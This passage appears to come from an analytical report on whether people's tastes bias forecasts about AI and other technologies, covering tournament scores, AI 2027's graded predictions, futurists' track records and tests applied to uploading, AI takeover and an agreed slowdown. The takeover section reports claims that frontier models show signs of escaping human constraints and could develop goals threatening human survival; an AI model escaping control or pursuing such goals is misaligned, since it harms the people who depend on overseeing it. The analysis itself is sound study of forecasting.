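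The groups also seem to disagree about what the evidence means. The METR finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, but the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants said such a finding would make them less worried, because it would show that testing works and would push governments to act. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, which is a useful way to find where two people's assumptions differ.

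If the assumptions are general, they should also influence forecasts about other subjects. Karger says that participants' estimates of different risks were correlated in the tournament, perhaps because some people think the world is more fragile than others do. That fits general assumptions, but it also fits Clancy's argument, since people who think the world is fragile may be drawn to studying how it could end. Rosenberg and colleagues say that concerned participants put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested a more telling test by asking whether they do so on most subjects or only on AI. If they trust such arguments only when the conclusion is that AI will kill us, it begins to look like special pleading rather than a general way of reasoning, good or bad.

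### What taste would predict

Karger and colleagues think something like motivated reasoning influenced the tournament's forecasts. People with strong views on AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't soon be tested.

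The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence for this. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse, because participants could earn a reward for estimating it accurately. Still, anyone who talks mostly to people who agree with them could make that mistake without wanting AI to be dangerous.

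One superforecaster who took part in the tournament argued in the comments that AI safety researchers are more tempted to favor their own view than superforecasters are. If the researchers are right, they are some of the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. The argument has some merit, although a calm forecast also suits a superforecaster's reputation.

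The bias needed to produce the tournament's gap is large, but not absurdly large. The experts' odds of extinction were about eight times the superforecasters', and Herd very roughly estimated that a typical thinker's biases multiply the odds by 6.6. If the experts' taste multiplied their odds by eight, their unbiased forecast would have been 0.38%, and the superforecasters were right. If the superforecasters' taste divided their odds by eight, their unbiased forecast would have been 3%, and the experts were right. If taste raised the experts' odds and lowered the superforecasters' by a factor of a little under three each, the answer would be about 1%. The tournament would have produced the same two medians in all three cases, and months of debate might well not have changed them. We should expect a lasting gap if taste is at work on either side, but we can't tell from the gap which side that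 is.

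## How forecasts with narrow appeal have turned out

The AI-risk experts and the superforecasters couldn't establish through debate which group was biased, but some of their predictions can now be checked against outcomes. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. These covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

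### The tournament's first results

On four questions about AI, progress was faster than most participants had expected. Three asked about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

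| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, though the results surprised them too. The ratio between the two columns works like a likelihood ratio. The MATH result, for example, was 2.3 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four probably reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If we count them as a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, which still favors the experts on the pace of AI.

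An earlier series of contests is harder to interpret. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH, MMLU and similar tests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, and still did in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the opposite, with experts even further off than forecasters. The two papers may be describing different groups of experts. Both report that progress exceeded most forecasts.

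Over all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts had also expected more from green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. So the experts may expect a lot from new technology in general, like the specialists in Tichy's Delphi surveys, and AI happened to be the field where high expectations were more accurate. Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

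None of this settles the dispute about extinction. In the 2023 project, the skeptics and their opponents both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next. A gold medal in mathematics is about equally likely whether or not advanced AI will eventually kill us, so it is almost no evidence either way. The tournament's more accurate forecasters were also about as worried as the others. But the skeptics had put much of the danger after 2100, and a skeptic who now expects powerful AI decades earlier should probably move some of that danger into this century.

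### Forecasts from people who expect the most

The tournament's experts were a mixed group. The 421 people who took a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, came much closer to being a subculture. They forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI analyzed their forecasts together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

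| Subject | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
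| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

If a taste for dramatic futures had inflated these forecasts, most outcomes should have fallen short of them. On the five tests of ability, the median forecast was too high once, too low twice and nearly exact twice. Revenue was almost double the forecast. Part of that miss came from the survey's outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

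A craving for doom doesn't explain the forecasts well either. OpenAI raised its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but the median respondent had put the chance of that increase at only 30%.

The respondents' error that looks most like bias was expecting public concern to rise about fivefold. In the 2022 tournament, people with strong views on AI risk also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Perhaps people absorbed in a subject are better at predicting how it will develop than how many others will come to care about it.

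Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the tests of ability, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The more dramatic view apparently neither helped nor hurt. However, these were one-year forecasts, and many only required extending a line on a graph, so a taste for drama had less room to influence them than it would have in a forecast for 2040.

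### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a better example of a scenario with narrow acceptance, and its early predictions are precise enough to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with the scenario's pace. In February 2026 they put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of that pace. In July they revised this to about 75%, which means that something the scenario reaches after 18 months takes 24. The project's latest range is 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures and the method of averaging.

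The result depends heavily on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, but counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Individual results also varied. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

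This is a self-assessment by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario. They decided which predictions to count, how to weigh them and whether the vaguer ones had come true. They don't seem to have been especially lenient, since they used the lower average as their headline figure. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's forum post from autumn 2025, was more favourable and put reality only about a month behind the scenario.

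A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* had done worst on its most important measure. The scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and this speedup scored only 17% in the project's own grading. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from the starting point. They had since concluded that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they thought when they wrote the scenario, but the speedup had grown at about the rate they expected. The critic then corrected the post. The reply is fair, but Kokotajlo and Lifland still overestimated how much AI was already helping, as one would expect enthusiasts to do.

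A commenter on the same post noted that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of fairly steady progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap to machines that outperform everyone. Only predictions from the first story can be checked so far. That story was also less peculiar, since many people who reject the leap expected AI to keep improving. Accurate predictions so far show that the scenario's authors know the technology, but they are evidence for the leap only to the extent that predicting it depends on the same knowledge.

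The same limit applies to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

### Who was furthest off

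In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares the main groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did so less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

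Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and some readers accused him of falling for company hype, so he has a reason to favor this conclusion. But he also includes forecasts he got wrong. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Almost no one expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics as soon as it did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve such a problem, for example one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected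 something like it, and the AI skeptic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The survey's respondents were the mainstream of the field, and their disbelief turned out to be poor evidence against an early solution.

On the economy, however, most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now. Anyone who assumed that rapid progress in AI would transform the economy just as rapidly has so far been wrong. That counts in favor of the economists who ask what will slow AI's economic effects, at least over a couple of years.

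### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Older forecasts allow a test of a simple kind of wishful thinking, the hope of not dying. In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people tend to predict a wonderful technology for the latest date at which they could still live to see it. Maes had reportedly looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and found that each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

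*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Of the 95 dated predictions it collected from 1950 onward, there were 55 for which the predictor's remaining lifespan could be estimated. If the law were true, most of those 55 dates should have fallen close to the predictor's expected death, but only 12 (22%) fell within five years of it.

The research group AI Impacts ran a second test on a later version of the data in *The Maes-Garreau Law*. Under the law, someone aged 30 should expect AI in about 50 years and someone aged 70 in about 10. But the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

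These results count against the strict version of the law. A weaker version, that people tend to predict AI within their own lifetimes, is harder to rule out, because a 25-year-old who wants to see AI has more than fifty years to choose from. AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying, whereas uploading might. The hope of escaping death could therefore have distorted the forecasts Maes collected but not these.

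Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which about a third of the predictions they attributed to experts put AI between 16 and 25 years away. One unflattering explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but far enough off that nobody will prove them wrong during their career.

A spreadsheet error led Armstrong and Sotala to conclude that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would have been damning for insiders. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, they had misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, thinking it recorded whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers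 put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

The typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the typical AI researcher. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes much of this gap to who enters the field, since people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. But AGI researchers may also have known something their colleagues didn't. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so we can't yet tell which explanation is right.

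Which old predictions people remember also depends on which researchers get quoted. This selection effect partly explains the joke that AI researchers have always promised AI in twenty years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that people who make public statements about AI predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The famous predictions from before 1980 were much too early. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right.

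### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Tyler Cowen once asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, and warned against picking only those famous for having been right. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to answer by looking at Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining people. They are also a good test case for the effect of taste, since they spent their working lives on futures that they and their fans enjoyed imagining.

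Karnofsky had a firm called Arb Research search about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein for predictions and score them. He considered only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov got about half of these right, Clarke had a similar rate, and Heinlein got about 35% right.

A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky found many of Asimov's successes detailed and far from obvious, but some of Heinlein's were safe, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that we would have conquered it, which guaranteed one success.

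The scoring is also debatable. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, and a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's LessWrong post. A person orbited the earth twelve years after the prediction, so the mark makes sense only if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people.

Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one would expect from thoughtful people who weren't trying very hard, and that forecasts of transformative AI deserve more trust because far more work has gone into them. He was arguing at the time that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to want futurists to look respectable.

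The programmer and blogger Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist predictions*, which started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Luu scored Patrick Dixon at 10%, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score properly.

Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% on the same list that Luu scored at 7%. Some of the difference comes from how each side treats near misses, such as a prediction that came true a year or two late. In a separate exercise, volunteers recruited through LessWrong graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, shows that these grades make 3, 6, 8 or 14 of the predictions true, depending on how one combines them.

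Luu criticizes Karnofsky for counting "weakly true" predictions as successes, and suggests that anything short of "true" is false. The reply objects that predicting an unlikely event for 2010 when it happens in 2011 is a very different kind of mistake from predicting one that never happens. Both have a point, because a year's delay hardly matters to someone deciding whether to take a strange scenario seriously, but it matters a lot to someone planning around the date.

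Luu also looked at what separated good forecasters from bad ones. The bad ones applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about each subject, and never seriously examined their past mistakes, while the good ones knew their subjects in depth and learned from their errors. Luu's examples of good forecasters include Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft, who must have been at least as keen on computers as Kurzweil was. If Luu is right, shallow knowledge causes more bad forecasts than enthusiasm does. But Luu chose the good forecasters from memory and admits that this may have biased the comparison.

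### Two failures and two successes

In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed huge rotating colonies in space, and in 1975 his admirers founded the L5 Society, named after a point near the moon's orbit where a colony could stay put. Their slogan was "L5 in '95." Their plans depended on cheap launches, which the Space Shuttle never provided, and nobody has built anything close to a colony. Luu found that most of O'Neill's other predictions were too distant to judge, but few of the rest had come true. Luu thinks O'Neill interpreted the evidence too generously in fields he considered underrated.

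Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy is an even better example of a prediction that would have suited its author. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. People's remaining life expectancy would then increase as they aged. But according to Luu, the actual gain at the time was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for reaching more than a year per year from 2011 to 2029.

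Rejecting the nuclear chain reaction because the idea came out of science fiction would have been a serious mistake. In 1932 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read a novel about atomic bombs by H. G. Wells. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard, then living in London, read about this and realized that if an atom could absorb one neutron and release two, the reaction would multiply. He was wrong at first about which elements would work, and nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938. But in December 1942 he was in Chicago when Enrico Fermi's team produced a self-sustaining chain reaction.

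The most recent success is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the story appeared, which is a more independent sign that it impressed people who knew the field. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared.

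### Why chosen cases can't give a base rate

Two successes out of four doesn't mean that half of such forecasts come true. Suppose that 50 out of a thousand forecasts with narrow appeal come true, a rate of 5%. Even if everyone describes each case accurately, people who remember 40 of the successes and 40 of the 950 failures will get a rate of 50%, and a debunker who collects a hundred absurd failures and one success will get about 1%.

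Recent scorecards for AI forecasts show the same problem. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts is a very small sample, and even a hundred picked this way would mainly tell us about loud predictions.

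Once a forecast comes true, people also tend to forget that it had narrow appeal. Few people remember nuclear chain reactions as an idea from a science-fiction novel now that they power cities, while space colonies still seem like a niche interest because they were never built. Anyone who decides today which old forecasts had narrow appeal will therefore overestimate how often such forecasts failed.

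To avoid this, researchers would have to choose the sources before looking at the outcomes. They could collect every dated prediction published between, say, 1950 and 2000 in the magazines, newsletters and conference proceedings of several enthusiast communities. People who didn't know the outcomes would then rate how much each prediction would have appealed to members and to outsiders, using surveys and letters from the time where possible. They would have to rate separately how likely each group thought the prediction was, because outsiders may have disliked a future and still thought it likely. Predictions that members copied from one another should count only once.

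The sample would also need a comparison group. Bold long-range predictions mostly fail, whoever makes them, so a 10% success rate for narrow-appeal forecasts would not by itself show that narrow appeal matters. Researchers should match each one with a forecast that had broader appeal but was about as specific, as distant and as surprising at the time. Narrow appeal would count against a forecast if the matched forecasts succeeded 20% of the time, but not if they also succeeded 10% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take roughly 200 independent forecasts in each group, many more than there are famous cases.

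Scoring so many predictions by hand would take a lot of work, but language models may make it practical. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model extract and score the predictions in an article by Asimov. Ten of them matched predictions that Arb had found, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb's human graders. This was a small trial on one article with fairly explicit predictions. A model's training data also covers how history turned out and what people think of Asimov, so it would be poorly suited to judging how likely or appealing a prediction seemed when he made it.

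Even a perfect sample of past forecasts would include no correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to study it if one had come true. The success rate for such forecasts would therefore be zero whether the danger had been tiny or large. Researchers could score only the earlier steps that the forecasters said would lead to extinction.

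## Tests for taste-driven belief, applied to three scenarios

Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 yet, so a reader who suspects that people believe one out of taste has to examine those people. Six tests can help, but a scenario may still come true even if its believers fail all six.

### Six tests

The most direct test compares how much people want an outcome with how likely they think it is. A researcher asks the two questions separately, as some Delphi studies do, before respondents see anyone else's answers. Wishful thinking may be influencing the forecasts if the people who want the outcome most also give it the highest probability, but probably isn't if the two answers are unrelated. However, people can come to want what they already expect, and someone who dreads an AI takeover may still want to have been right about it, so the researcher should also ask respondents how they would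 feel if AI turned out to be harmless and their last ten years of work had been unnecessary.

Another test is whether people would accept the same argument for an outcome they dislike. It resembles the "reversal test" that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 for people who oppose a change. Someone who thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent has to say whether making them less intelligent would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need a reason to believe the present level is best. Otherwise, they may just prefer whatever exists. The reversal test is about values, but a version for forecasts can keep the argument and replace the welcome conclusion with an unwelcome one. For example, a person who extends a trend line to predict a cure for aging should be willing to extend a similar line to predict homemade plagues. If they refuse, they should be able to name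 a relevant difference. But because no two arguments are exactly alike, a clever person can nearly always find some difference. It helps if people write down what they count as a good argument before they learn its conclusion.

People who sacrifice money, friends or a career for a belief are less likely to hold it for show. But the sacrifice proves only that they are sincere, and a sincere belief can still come from taste. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks if the person gains fame or a warmer welcome somewhere else. It also doesn't prove that they think the outcome is likely. Someone who pays $100,000 for a chance at something they value at $10 million only has to believe that the chance is better than 1%. Sacrifices are most informative when people make them within their own community, as when a safety researcher announces that the risk is low, because the belief then goes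 against the community's taste.

If groups with very different tastes reach the same view independently, their agreement is hard to attribute to taste. An analyst can check for independence by using dates, citations and shared vocabulary to trace where each group got the idea, and by asking what each would gain if people believed it. The groups may still share a source that nobody has noticed, or have different reasons for wanting the same conclusion.

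Believers can also make short-run predictions or bets. The two sides should look for something that one expects within a year or two and the other doesn't, and agree on who will judge it. It is a bad sign if believers can't name anything, or if their predictions fail and their confidence stays the same. Failing to name anything isn't always their fault, though, because people who disagree about 2100 often expect the same things next year. Betting on extinction itself works poorly. Since nobody could collect after a catastrophe, the doubter has to pay first, say $100 now against $200 in ten years if humanity is still around. But a believer who borrowed $100 from a bank at 5% interest would owe only $163 after ten years, and the bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either. Even someone certain of doom should prefer the loan, so turning down the bet isn't evidence of what a believer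 really expects.

Finally, each side can try to state the other's case so well that the other side accepts it. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an ideological Turing test. In a strict version, judges from one side try to tell real statements by their allies from imitations by their opponents. People who fail don't know the case they are rejecting, so their rejection is weak evidence against it. Passing shows that people know the case, but not that they judge it fairly, since a good lawyer can also state the other side's case.

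### A society of uploaded minds

Uploading does badly on the comparison of wanting and expecting, since many of its best-known forecasters hope that it will save them from death.

The reversal test replaces the pleasant version of uploading with an unpleasant one, in which a company copies one skilled worker's mind a million times and runs the copies without pay. Both versions require the same brain scanning and large enough computers. An enthusiast who gives uploading a 50% chance but won't take the unpleasant version seriously needs to explain why. They could reasonably reply that governments would ban it, but then they must also consider that governments might ban uploading altogether.

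Some believers in uploading have paid to have their bodies frozen, which suggests that they are sincere, but they might do this even if they thought uploading had only a very small chance of working. It would be stronger evidence if many religious people who find uploading repugnant still expected it to work. Enthusiasts could also commit to a near-term prediction, for example that by 2032 someone will scan a trained mouse's brain and run a simulation that remembers the way through a maze.

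So the enthusiasts' endorsement adds little. Unpopularity also lowers the probability directly, by an amount that depends on why people dislike the idea. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021), Karnofsky argued that nearly any detailed description of a perfect society repels people. Such a society sounds dull because nobody has anything to struggle against, homogeneous because the writer can describe only a few ways of life, and alien because it lacks many things that people value about their present lives but couldn't easily list. An uploaded society could have all three faults, and would seem especially alien because its members would have no bodies.

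Karnofsky collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The highest-rated one emphasized freedom. People could do whatever they wanted as long as they left others alone, and everyone could afford whatever they wanted. This surprised him, since most respondents were on the political left. A utopia centered on government did very badly. If the preference for freedom carries over to uploading, people will object much less to a world in which anyone may upload than to one in which everyone has uploaded.

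People may resist uploading less in practice than the low ratings suggest. Karnofsky points out that a description of today's world might have horrified most people a thousand years ago, or even fifty. They or their descendants accepted it because it arrived gradually. Uploading could arrive the same way, perhaps starting with implants that replace damaged parts of the brain. Attitudes to uploading are already becoming more favorable.

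A forecaster who has considered only whether uploading is possible should therefore lower their credence in a mostly uploaded society. Someone who gives uploading a 20% chance of becoming feasible this century, and a 25% chance that most people would then choose it, should give the whole scenario 5%. If attitudes keep warming and the second figure rises to 40%, the scenario's probability rises to 8%. A smaller society of uploads needs much less approval, because software is easy to copy and a hundred volunteers could become millions if nobody stopped them.

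### An AI takeover

Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so if taste is behind the forecast, it is more likely the desire to be important. That is a reason to look at what believers have given up.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Smith 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing. But the post announcing the resignation had 170 million views, so Coxon also became famous. The episode is good evidence that some people who build these systems are really afraid of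 them, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

Independent agreement would be stronger evidence, and in November 2026 some seemed to come from an unlikely source, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. The journal published an essay signed Qing Yuan on the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports the China analyst Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about existential risk.

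The Party's theorists don't share the tastes of Bay Area rationalists, so the essay passes half of the test. It is much less clear that they reached the idea independently. The warning is a single sentence, with no argument or source, in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. English-language writers on AI risk have used the phrase "intelligence explosion" for decades, although jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the Chinese term in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst".

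The idea had also been reaching China from America. Cowhig's *2026* (2026) translates a September report in which the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, relayed a story from the American news site Axios about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Counting the researchers, Axios, the *Global Times* and *Qiushi* as four independent sources may therefore mean counting the same three people four times. *Qiushi*'s website then republished the first part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), which also adds no independent evidence.

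There are Chinese sources too. In January the *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The AI policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe says in an interview, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), that China's official AI safety framework, updated in September, names loss of control as a risk. So officials had domestic advice to draw on, though the advisers have presumably read much of the same literature as everyone else. The remark about models escaping constraints may also refer to actual incidents. If so, Chinese and American observers are reacting to the same evidence, which is better than copying each other's opinions but doesn't provide two separate bodies of evidence.

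The warning isn't clearly against the Party's interests. The essay argues for global governance of AI and praises a new international organization based in Shanghai, and a danger that no country can handle alone supports that argument. But Beijing had dismissed American alarm as "fearmongering" in September, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), so printing the warning was probably somewhat uncomfortable.

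The essay looks like a mostly borrowed idea that somebody in authority found credible enough to print, which is slight evidence that the danger is real. Suppose that, given how widely the idea was circulating, the journal would run such a sentence with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. A credence of 10% in a takeover would then rise to about 14%.

Some believers have also made predictions that people can check soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, and a potential takeover within six to twelve months. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that will be only weak evidence against him. A forecaster who gave a takeover that year a 10% chance would have given a 90% chance to a year without one, and a forecaster who gave it 0.1% would have given 99.9%, so such a year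 would hardly favor the second forecaster. The prediction of very rapid progress is a better test, because it should come true within the year if Christiano is right.

Most participants in the 2023 project on AI risk passed the test of stating the other side's case, and still disagreed. Few people have tried the reversal test. It would involve checking whether believers trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects, and asking skeptics whether they would accept "this has never happened before" as an argument against a cure for cancer.

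The narrow appeal of an AI takeover scenario is no reason to assign it a lower probability than the arguments support, because an AI wouldn't need anyone's approval to take over. Only people who had raised their estimate by treating enthusiastic believers as neutral, independent witnesses should lower it. Public dislike could reduce the risk by leading people to slow AI down, but a slowdown is a scenario with its own problems.

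### An agreed slowdown of AI

For years, many people who feared AI thought that slowing it down was hardly worth discussing. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that this was partly a matter of taste. She noticed that her acquaintances in AI safety were willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, but thought it delusional to try to get large numbers of people to cooperate. They were enthusiastic about tackling obstacles in technical research but treated obstacles to a slowdown as reasons to give up. She wrote that the field of technical safety wouldn't exist if people had treated its obstacles the same way.

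This amounts to a reversal test, and Grace suggests several motives for failing it. Some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save their own generation from death. Others loved technology and hated looking like Luddites, or found building minds too fascinating to oppose. Many disliked the idea of conflict with AI researchers, some of whom were their friends.

Grace admits that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community. Her opponents also had serious arguments, especially that careful developers would slow down while reckless ones carried on. She replies that countries have held back many valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear power and human genetic modification, often without a treaty. She also questions whether AI is really an arms race. In one of her simple games, two players have ten units each and building AI costs one. A player who builds alone takes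 everything the other has, but if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. The average result for a player is:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player holds back | −10 | 0 |

When the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%, these payoffs make it best for each player to do whatever the rival does, so both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to. A player should always build below 45% and never build above 90%. The exact thresholds mean little because Grace invented the payoffs, but the game shows how belief in the danger affects the chance of a slowdown. Countries that think the risk is small will race, and if the people most worried about AI assume that nobody will cooperate, they won't ask anyone to. In 2022 the slowdown's narrow appeal made it less likely in this way.

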